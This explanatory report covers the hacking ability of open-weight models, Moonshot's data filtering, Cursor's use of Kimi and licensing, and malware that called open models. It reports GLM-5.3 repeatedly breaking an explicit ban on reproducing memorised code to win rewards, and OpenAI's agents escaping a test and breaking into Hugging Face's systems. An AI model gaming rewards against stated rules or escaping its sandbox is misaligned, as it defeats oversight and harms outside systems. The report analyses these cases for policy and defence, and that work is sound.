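CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note, and placed it about four months behind leading American systems. A lag in months is easier to understand than a benchmark score, but it depends on a statistical model. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. This lets CAISI compare models that were not all given the same tests.

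On the agency's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%. CAISI plots the best American and Chinese models by date, so readers can see when American models first had a Chinese model's current ability. If the September estimate used the same method, the four months are the time between American models reaching that ability and the Chinese model reaching it.

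Anthropic's ExploitBench result fits this estimate, since GLM-5.3 roughly matched a model announced about four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap, of six to seven months, on Epoch AI's own cyber index. Neither figure is a forecast of when the next open-weight model will catch up.

Irregular's tests required longer attacks than ExploitBench did. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models did much better in separate evaluations, but the sets of scenarios differed, so 12 of 12 and 3 of 13 aren't directly comparable. The result suggests that GLM-5.3 is not yet as good at whole operations as it is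 at individual exploits. Z.AI had said something similar at launch, according to KrASIA: the model was better at reviewing code and finding flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

### Answers from memory

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs it gave an early clue, and in others it supported a finding the model had already made, so the figure does not mean that 80% of the successes were false.

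Memory can help a model find faults that testers plant in public code. Suppose the online shop's code is public, and a tester changes "50 or more" to "more than 50" in the delivery rule. A model that memorised the original can detect the change without working out what the rule should be. It would have no memorised version of private code to compare. Memory also helps less with an old flaw that nobody has discovered, because the memorised version contains the same flaw. The test may therefore overestimate how well GLM-5.3 would find new flaws in real software.

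To guard against cheating in its own CyberGym tests, Z.AI had removed the project's version history and allowed connections only to a few sites needed for installing tools. These steps don't remove what a model learned in training. Irregular found the same problem in closed models, so it is a weakness of tests built from public code.

A further test matters more to people who want to use the model as an agent. Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers, Pogorelec reports. The researchers interpreted this as reward hacking, in which a model breaks a rule to get a result that earns a reward. Z.AI had tried to prevent such behaviour during training, according to DeepLearning.AI's article.

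A company that self-hosts GLM-5.3 for defensive work can't assume that the model will obey an instruction such as "do not touch the payment server." The harness has to block access to that server. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions.

### Arguments over the release

Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to the restricted access that Anthropic had chosen for Mythos. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools too, rather than leaving them to a few companies with closed models. This is a strong argument, because large companies depend on open-source software maintained by volunteers, who may never be invited to a programme such as Project Glasswing. Open weights let those volunteers use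 the model without an invitation if they have a suitable machine or a host.

On August 17, three days after the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman linked to Z.AI's announcement and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes the post and points out that it came weeks after OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had kept the weights of the model behind those agents private, which didn't prevent the attack, but it could stop the agents once it discovered what they were doing. Z.AI can't stop a copy of GLM-5.3 that runs on somebody else's server.

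DeepLearning.AI's article suggested in August that the alarm might be greater than the threat, because Kimi K3 had produced no full exploits on ExploitBench. That was reasonable evidence about Kimi K3, but Anthropic later counted 50 full exploits for GLM-5.3, the next leading open-weight model, which makes the argument much weaker.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that defenders can also benefit from the model. Anthropic and Z.AI therefore agree that the weights help both groups, but disagree about whether wide access helps defenders enough to justify the risk. None of the evaluations settles this, because they measure what the model can do, not who would use it first or how quickly software makers would respond.

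OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the debate because they sell closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and stricter rules for open weights could protect their business. Z.AI also has a commercial interest, since the release advertises its paid coding service. These interests are a good reason to prefer results that outsiders can repeat, but they don't make Anthropic's measurements wrong. The assessments by CAISI and Japan's institute support Anthropic's view that the model is unusually capable.

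Anthropic also called for government testing, which would reduce the need to rely on a developer or its competitors. If testing is completed during a staged release, the developer can still decide to wait. Once the weights are public, testers can still warn software makers and help hosts decide what to block. A government that found a serious danger would need either the developer's cooperation or the legal power to stop the release. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by traeai, called the spread of very strong hacking abilities "inevitable". If he is right, testing and delays can still give defenders time to prepare, though two weeks may be too little for many of them.

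## Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving hacking data out of training

Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, but the released weights still contained the hacking ability. Moonshot AI tried to reduce the ability itself in Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model on October 24, 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping the model's general coding skills. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4.

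It kept to that date. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts the release on November 4 and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) puts it on November 5, probably because of time zones. Anyone can download the files from Hugging Face under Moonshot's own licence. Like Kimi K3, the model is so large that most people will use it through a host.

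### How good Kimi K3 was at hacking

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training, so K3's test results serve as a baseline. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 could not complete a full exploit on ExploitBench. They also had it attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

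K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. The network had a deliberate route in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The two institutes therefore concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

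Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as much more reliable over long sessions than earlier open-weight models, because it kept track of an attack and recovered when an approach failed. But in vulnerability research, K3 didn't get as far as proving that a flaw could do damage.

K3's training data may have lacked hacking examples by accident. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain K3's weak cyber results. A model with safeguards against hacking would presumably produce few examples of it for K3 to learn from. The accusation is unproven, and a gap in the training data could have other causes.

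### What Moonshot removed

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter post written with AI support, Maier (2026) summarises Moonshot's account, in which the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot attributes the rise to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security content in the data for mid-training, a stage between the main run on general text and post-training. The company says it removed both for the open-weight release.

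Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, and The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says the material had "naturally embedded" itself in the training data. That is plausible for web text, but a reinforcement-learning task needs a target and a way to score the attempt, so someone had probably chosen to include these tasks. Z.AI similarly made GLM-5.3's hacking skill sound accidental by calling it "emergent".

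Moonshot AI also filtered the data late in training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model a post-trained version of K3, which suggests that K3.1 Pro retains whatever K3 learned about security in its main training run. If so, "never learned" is too strong a description of the model, because the filtering removed material only from the later training.

### What the 9.5-point gap means

Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering with an internal test called xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. Maier explains that the agent receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and must get the program to run code of the agent's choice while the usual defences are on. A task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds. K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a version trained without the filtering solved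 90.5%.

The comparison is useful because few developers publish one. Comparing K3.1 Pro only with K3 would mix the effects of the filtering and the other training.

But the gap is small in practical terms. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.905 gives p ≈ 0.54, and 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.810 gives p ≈ 0.43.

If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of success, the filtered model would solve 89% of the tasks within four attempts and 94% within five. Someone using it would need one or two more attempts to match the unfiltered version. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the agent might never solve some tasks, however often it tried.

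The test also appears to be very small. Moonshot published scores of 81.0, 90.5, 85.7 and 57.1 for four models, which match 17, 19, 18 and 12 tasks out of 21. If the test has 21 tasks, the filtering made a difference of two. The standard error of that difference, treating the two results as independent, would be

√(0.857 × 0.143 × 2 ÷ 21) ≈ 0.108, or 10.8 percentage points,

which is larger than the gap itself. This probably overstates the noise, since both versions faced the same tasks, and the real number of tasks could be a multiple of 21. Even so, the result is weak evidence that the filtering reduced the model's exploit skill at all, and it can't show by how much.

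No outside group seems to have published a test of the filtering claim by early December 2026. Outsiders can measure K3.1 Pro's hacking skill now that they have the weights, but they would also need the unfiltered version to check the effect of the filtering.

### Better than K3, and better than GLM-5.3

Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro still beats its predecessor at hacking. The company's full score table, which appears in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives an idea of how far it has come:

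| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | xdev-bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | – | – | 85.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | – |

UK AISI and CAISI had scored K3 at 32% on ExploitBench three months earlier. Different testers may get different results, but these scores are probably comparable, because the two institutes scored GLM-5.2 at 24% and Z.AI reported 24.4%. If so, K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score even though Moonshot had removed the security data. The filtering may still have slowed the improvement.

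Moonshot's stated aim is "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Maier reports that Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The table is consistent with K3.1 Pro being behind closed models, since all three score higher. But K3.1 Pro also scores well above GLM-5.3, which CAISI had called the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. By Moonshot's own figures, the release probably raised the level of hacking skill that people could download.

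The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than K3.1 Pro on xdev-bench-hard, though only by one task if the benchmark has 21. If DeepSeek has published that version's weights, attackers already had a model about as good on this test, and the filtering kept K3.1 Pro from surpassing it.

### A limit that moves with the closed models

Moonshot's rule compares an open model with closed ones, so it has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3. An open model can add risk even if it only matches a closed one. In their stricter framework, Tse and colleagues say that developers should trigger safety measures at lower capability levels for open-weight models than for closed ones.

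The rule also permits more as closed models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a UK AISI test, published in December, that used a simulated network called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had automated defences and no planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

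The test had important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test still shows how capable a model Moonshot's rule could allow a developer to release, since the rule would permit publishing weights with GPT-6 Astra's abilities once closed models have moved beyond Astra. The Decoder cites AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, so developers could soon have to decide whether to publish such weights.

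### Why missing knowledge may last longer than a refusal

A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds, and further training can get the model to provide it, as happened with gpt-oss. If the model lacks the knowledge, an attacker has to find suitable data and train the model on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times better than earlier safeguards added after training. The team saw no loss of unrelated skills.

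Anthropic reported a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), in which it removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's advantage over random guessing on questions about these weapons fell by about a third, and it kept its ordinary abilities.

Both experiments concerned weapons, mainly biological ones, and the results may not carry over to hacking. Much of the dangerous biology is specialist knowledge that appears in a small share of ordinary text, so a filter can remove it without removing much else. Hacking depends more on skill, which a model can improve through practice. That practice is easy to grade because a computer can check immediately whether an exploit worked. Both teams also filtered the data before the main training run, whereas Moonshot apparently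 started from a model that had already completed its main training.

### The skills that repair and attack have in common

Suppose the online shop accepts an order for minus one jacket and pays the customer the jacket's price. A programmer notices that the accounts don't add up and asks a coding agent to find out why. The agent reads the order code, suspects that nothing checks for negative quantities, places a test order to confirm it, and then adds a check. A thief's agent would do the same until the last step, when it would place more orders instead.

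No filter could remove the steps that hacking shares with programming without ruining the model for coding. It would have to remove bug reports, tests that provoke a crash, and explanations of why a repair works. Even a plain list of changes to a program can teach a model about security, because many of those changes fix security flaws.

Other flaws take much more specialised work to exploit. In a browser or an operating system, attackers who have found a way to crash the program may still have to get past several defences before they can run their own code. Programmers seldom need those techniques for ordinary repairs, so filtering has the best chance of working here. K3 was a strong coding model but completed no exploits on ExploitBench, which suggests that a model can be good at coding without having all the skills needed for hacking, at least at K3's level.

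If that is right, the filtering should have hurt K3.1 Pro most in the last stages of an exploit. Xdev-bench-hard can't show this, because it only records whether the agent succeeded. Moonshot could test this by running both versions on ExploitBench and reporting how often each reached each stage.

It is also uncertain whether the filtering harmed ordinary coding. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3, and 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5. IT之家 also reports results from Agent Arena, an outside ranking based on how real users' agent sessions go. Over more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall. Coding improved between the two models, but isolating the filtering's effect would require comparing K3.1 Pro's coding scores with those of the unfiltered version.

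### What others could put back

People can give a filtered model the missing knowledge without changing its weights. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This is a bigger problem for coding agents than for chatbots, because agents read technical documents as part of their work and their harness may let them search the web. K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a large amount of code and documentation. Documents can't fully replace practice, but a model that already understands code will get more out of them.

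Further training could restore more. Z.AI used post-training alone to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which is far better at hacking, so a well-equipped team could probably add back at least part of what Moonshot left out of K3.1 Pro. Few teams could afford to train a model this large, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. However, one such group could share its altered version.

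Moonshot's published results don't show how K3.1 Pro would perform after such training. Applying the same worst-case fine-tuning to the filtered and unfiltered models would show whether filtering makes an attacker's work slower or more expensive. That matters more than the two models' scores before fine-tuning, because the added time or expense is the main advantage filtering is supposed to have over refusals.

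### What defenders lose

Security teams write exploits too. A maintainer with 200 reported flaws and time to fix 20 wants to know which ones an attacker could use, and a working exploit is the most convincing evidence. A security team may also need to reproduce an attack to check that a fix stops it. Tse and colleagues list vulnerability research and incident response among the benefits of open weights, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines.

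Moonshot similarly argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This argument is somewhat weaker for a model whose security training has been removed. Still, finding and fixing flaws takes less specialised skill than exploiting them, so a good filter might preserve most of the model's defensive value. But Moonshot's test measures only exploits. Testing whether K3.1 Pro writes secure code and notices flaws as often as the unfiltered version would show what defenders lost.

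Security teams probably lost little from the filtering, for the same reason that attackers lost little. Both can give the model more attempts at a working exploit, or use GLM-5.3, whose developer trained it for security work. One developer's filtering can't remove a skill from open models that others have already published. If a later filter worked much better than this one, careful companies might be the only ones to go without that skill.

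## Cursor: losing a closed model and building on an open one

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, under a licence that lets other companies build products on it. Anysphere, the American start-up behind Cursor, did so. Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents, and it serves as a harness for several models, including Claude, OpenAI's models and its own model, Composer. In 2026 users discovered that Composer was a derivative of Kimi K2.5. Later that year, Cursor nearly lost access to OpenAI's models because Cursor had a new owner. Cursor depended on both suppliers, but OpenAI could switch off access to its models, whereas Moonshot could only enforce its licence.

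### OpenAI's notice

Elon Musk's SpaceX absorbed his AI developer xAI in February 2026. Reuters journalists Shah and Kalia report that in June it announced a deal to buy Cursor's developer, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract under which it supplied models to Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of November 12, the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep the existing models but get no new ones.

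OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. Its complaint was about SpaceX, and it did not accuse Cursor of breaking its terms. OpenAI wrote that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. That admission concerned distillation, which here meant training xAI's models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, a model with strong hacking skills, and wanted to be sure that customers would use it within the terms.

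This is only OpenAI's account, and OpenAI and SpaceX were not on good terms. SpaceX sells the competing Grok models, and in May a jury had rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI because he filed it too late. Outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's decision came from concern about misuse and how much from the rivalry.

### What happened on November 12

OpenAI extended Cursor's access on November 12 instead of cutting it off, and set no new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Three months earlier, OpenAI had refused to supply Cursor with any new models.

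OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers use its models and their outputs. It has not published them, and neither company disclosed the financial terms, as Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes. Clubic repeats unconfirmed speculation from TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before it goes public, and that SpaceX may have hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

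The cutoff would have inconvenienced users but not stopped most of their work. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell says OpenAI accounts for only about 5% of the editor's model traffic. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models for chat and agent requests by entering their own OpenAI key, a code that identifies a paying customer. The key would not have worked for autocomplete, cloud agents or Cursor's command-line tool. They could also have installed OpenAI's Codex extension in the editor.

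With their own keys, developers would have become OpenAI's direct customers, and OpenAI could have monitored accounts and closed them itself without relying on SpaceX to keep to a contract. The plan would have removed the intermediary OpenAI distrusted while keeping most of the developers as customers.

### How users recognised Kimi in Composer

Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 in March 2026 did not mention Kimi. A developer called Fynn then found that responses from Cursor's API contained an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. After users pressed for an explanation, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson confirmed that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, as did Moonshot's official account. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer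 about the origins of future models.

BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot staff had also compared the two models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, and found them identical. Outsiders can sometimes run such a test without seeing the weights, for example by sending unusual text to both models and comparing the token counts. A match is a strong clue but doesn't prove that one model is derived from the other, because a developer could copy a published tokenizer and train new weights. Cursor's admission confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

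Cursor's research team explains the choice in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team compared possible base models on their coding knowledge, their ability to track a program's state, and how well they predicted the text of Cursor's codebase. It also considered how efficiently each would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Composer 2.5, released in May, uses the same base, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

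### What Cursor added

Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code. Most of this training used sequences of 32,000 tokens. Cursor then ran a shorter stage with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks. To check that the extra pretraining was worthwhile, the team tried it at three sizes on a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards in later reinforcement learning.

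The team ran Composer's own reinforcement learning in Cursor's harness, with tools equivalent to those customers have. They rewarded code that was correct, concise and well written, and penalized habits that would annoy a user, such as writing a to-do list and not finishing it. They also had to intervene when the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

A further penalty discouraged the model from spending too long on easy tasks:

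C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x measures effort, combining the number of tokens, tool requests and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. Suppose k is 1 and q is 0.5. The first three units of effort then add 2 points to the penalty, as do the seven units from 8 to 15. An extra file search therefore adds more to the penalty when the model is fixing one line than when it is far into a long repair.

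Composer 2 also learned to summarise its progress when a session became too long. The final reward applied to the summaries as well as the actions, so the model became less likely to write summaries that left out important details.

The finished model scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the repair benchmark that covers several programming languages. It scored 61.3 on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its engineers' real sessions. The typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the public repair benchmarks, and has a much shorter description. These differences make CursorBench closer to everyday work, but the score warrants some caution because Cursor wrote the test, trained the model and built the harness.

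eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model. By that count, Cursor used about three times as much computing for its further training as Moonshot had used for the base. The figure doesn't measure how much of the model's skill came from each company. It also doesn't affect the licence, which covers derivatives however much further training they receive.

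### What the licence asked of Cursor

Kimi K2.5 is released under a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence requires anyone who passes on copies to include its copyright notice. Cursor offers Composer as a service, so customers receive text, not the model's weights. Under the standard licence, Cursor would therefore not have had to mention Kimi.

Moonshot's modification requires a company to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in any commercial product that has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Cursor's revenue puts it over the threshold. In November 2025 the company announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. BestHub reaches the same conclusion from Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation, but the clause doesn't depend on valuation.

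Moonshot staff publicly questioned whether Cursor had followed the licence and paid. Moonshot's official account later congratulated Cursor and said it had authorised the use through a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. These positions are compatible because a model's owner can offer it to everyone on one set of terms and agree on different terms with a particular customer. It's unclear from the companies' statements whether Cursor's arrangement excused it from displaying the name, so it's uncertain whether Cursor ever broke the licence.

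### The same new owner, two different suppliers

The modified MIT licence does not depend on who owns the company using the model. When SpaceX bought Cursor, the public licence gave Moonshot no right to cancel it and no way to switch off copies of K2.5. Cursor's arrangement with Fireworks might have had a clause about a change of ownership, as OpenAI's contract did. But if Fireworks had ended the arrangement, Cursor could have run the weights elsewhere, as long as it displayed the model's name.

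Composer also made OpenAI's threat less serious, because Cursor could offer its users a model that OpenAI could not withdraw. Developing Composer was expensive, since it required Cursor to have its own researchers, training data and a great deal of computing, none of which it needed to use OpenAI's models under contract.

Moonshot can still influence Cursor through future models, by keeping the weights of its next model private or publishing them on terms that Cursor can't accept. Cursor could then keep using K2.5 indefinitely, but it would need to find another base or do more of the training itself to keep up with competitors. Kimi K3.1 Pro already comes with Moonshot's own licence, so Cursor would have to check new conditions before moving Composer to it. OpenAI had similar influence in August, when it refused to supply Cursor with new models.

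### What licences can require

The table compares the licences of five models. Companies that share copies of the weights have different obligations from companies that only sell access to a model.

| Licence | Example | When sharing the weights | When selling access only | Banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Include the licence, keep existing notices, mark changed files | Nothing | None |
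| MIT | GLM-5.2 | Include the copyright and licence notice | Nothing | None |
| Moonshot's modified MIT | Kimi K2.5 | As MIT | Large products must display the model's name | None |
| Mistral's modified MIT | Devstral 2 | As MIT, but companies above $20 million a month need a separate licence | The same revenue limit | None |
| BigCode OpenRAIL-M | StarCoder | Pass on the bans to the next user | Pass on the bans to customers | Several, including making malware |

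Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission, which reassures companies that plan to use a model for years. It also lets users use the contributors' patents, but a user who sues over patents in the same software loses that permission. The MIT licence has no explicit patent terms. For most people who run a model on their own machine, there is almost no practical difference between the two licences.

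Mistral and Moonshot set the same monthly revenue threshold but impose different terms above it. Moonshot requires companies to credit it, while Mistral withdraws permission until they negotiate a commercial licence, which they will presumably have to pay for. Both approaches leave students and small firms free to use the model and let the developer gain something from its most successful users.

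A licence can also ban harmful uses. BigCode's licence for StarCoder forbids using the model to create malware, and requires anyone who shares the model or offers it as a service to impose the same bans on their own users. A developer could go further and require large hosts to pass a security review before offering the model. The review could cover how the host monitors customers and responds to misuse, which could restore some of the checks a developer loses on release. But the developer would need staff to run the reviews, and would have to be willing to turn away hosts that help make its model popular.

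### Who can enforce a licence

Usually only the owner of the rights can sue, so a user like Fynn can expose a possible breach but has no claim of their own. Free software licences are legally enforceable, at least in the United States. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied parts of a hobbyist's model-railway software without giving the credit the licence required. A federal appeals court ruled that ignoring such conditions can infringe copyright, even though the software was free. An owner who wins such a case may get damages or a court order to stop the use.

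Model weights are a harder case than software. It isn't clear that copyright protects them, because they are calculated by a training program rather than written by a person. If copyright doesn't apply, the developer would have to rely on contract law and show that the user accepted the terms. That is easy if the user clicked "agree" on a download page, and much harder if they got the file from someone else.

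Enforcing a licence is also slow. Moonshot would have had to go to court, probably in the United States, to force Cursor to stop using K2.5. OpenAI only had to give notice and stop answering requests on the chosen day. The terms of a hosted service may be no clearer than those of a licence, but the provider can enforce them without going to court.

### Companies with assets and anonymous users

People often say that licences bind companies with money to lose but not anonymous users. Cursor's case partly supports this. The company had a valuable product, customers who could inspect its responses and a reputation to protect. It acknowledged Kimi within days of the discovery, and no court was involved. A company that ignored a licence would also risk trouble raising money or selling itself, since buyers' lawyers check a company's rights to its technology.

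But a company with assets may still break a developer's terms. OpenAI says xAI, a large company with plenty to lose, broke OpenAI's terms, and the admission came from Musk's testimony in court. Distillation is hard to detect from outside because the new model has its own weights and may have its own tokenizer. Wealthy companies can also afford long legal disputes, or negotiate terms that smaller users don't get.

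An anonymous user who runs a model at home is even harder for the developer to act against. A thief who uses StarCoder to write a program that steals card numbers from an online shop breaks BigCode's licence, but BigCode can't see it happen and doesn't know whom to sue. If the police find the thief, the penalties for the theft will matter far more than a claim over the licence.

A licence can still hinder anonymous users who depend on a company. A host that has agreed to apply the licence's malware ban to its customers has a contractual reason to close the account of anyone who breaks it, and the developer can hold the host responsible if it refuses. The developer can also ask a site such as Hugging Face to remove a derivative that breaks the licence.

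## LameHug and PromptLock: malware that called open models

A licence that forbids malware helps only if someone notices the malware and can stop it. In the summer of 2025, security researchers found two malicious programs that depended on open-weight models. LameHug sent its requests to a hosted model, so the hosting company could have cut off its access. PromptLock used a model on a private server, without a hosting company.

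Most malware contains finished code, but LameHug and PromptLock contained requests in ordinary language. They sent these requests to a model and ran the commands or code it returned, much like a coding agent whose harness never asks for permission. Attackers may like this method because the code can change from one run to the next, leaving antivirus programs less to recognise. However, the malware stops working when it can't reach a model.

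### LameHug and its hosted model

On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned that government bodies had received emails that appeared to come from a ministry official. The attachment was a program disguised as a document. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the program called Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's coding models, through Hugging Face's API. The model generated commands that gathered details of the infected computer and copied documents from its folders. The program then sent the details and documents to computers the attackers controlled.

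CERT-UA has moderate confidence that the group APT28 was responsible. Russian special services control APT28, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement by SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that CERT-UA belongs to.

The targets were real, but the attack may have been a trial. According to Cato Networks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025), the code was simpler than APT28's usual work and did not hide its use of an AI service. The requests were also fixed in advance, so the attackers could have written the commands themselves, and Qwen's model probably added little to what APT28 could already do.

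Alibaba did not run the model and could not see the requests, but Hugging Face could require an access key with each one. Cato estimates that the attackers used about 270 of these keys. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* leaves open whether the program carried a key at all, but it relies on another company's summary, while Cato examined the program itself. Hugging Face's free tier did not require a credit card, so the accounts may have revealed little about their owners.

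Before anyone had a copy of the malware, Hugging Face would have had trouble recognising its requests, because a system administrator might also ask for commands that list a computer's hardware or copy its documents. Once CERT-UA had a copy, the fixed wording made the requests easy to identify, and Hugging Face could block them whichever key they came with. Revoking keys one at a time would have worked less well against an attacker with hundreds of them. Cato does not report what happened to the keys.

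The web address that LameHug used for the model includes the name of Hyperbolic, a company that hosts AI models, which suggests that Hugging Face passed the requests on to Hyperbolic's machines. Alibaba gave up the power to stop LameHug when it published the model's weights, but Hugging Face, and probably Hyperbolic, could have stopped it.

Hugging Face could also have deleted the model's page, but that would have inconvenienced everyone else who used the model, and the attackers could have moved to another host.

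The staff who run the ministries' networks also had a chance to catch the malware. Splunk's *Analytics Story* describes traffic to this model on Hugging Face as abnormal in most business networks, so a ministry that doesn't build AI software could block it or investigate any computer that sends it. A software company would find this harder, because its programmers might use Hugging Face every day. Both could still look for older warning signs, such as a program disguised as a document or a computer that suddenly copies all its files.

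### PromptLock and its private server

Less than a month after OpenAI published gpt-oss, ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware typically locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, got its code from gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. ESET had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, but had not seen the program in any attack.

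PromptLock turned out to be a university experiment, as NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, and his colleagues built it to see whether a model could run a ransomware attack without a human operator. ESET added PromptLock's academic origin to its report on September 3.

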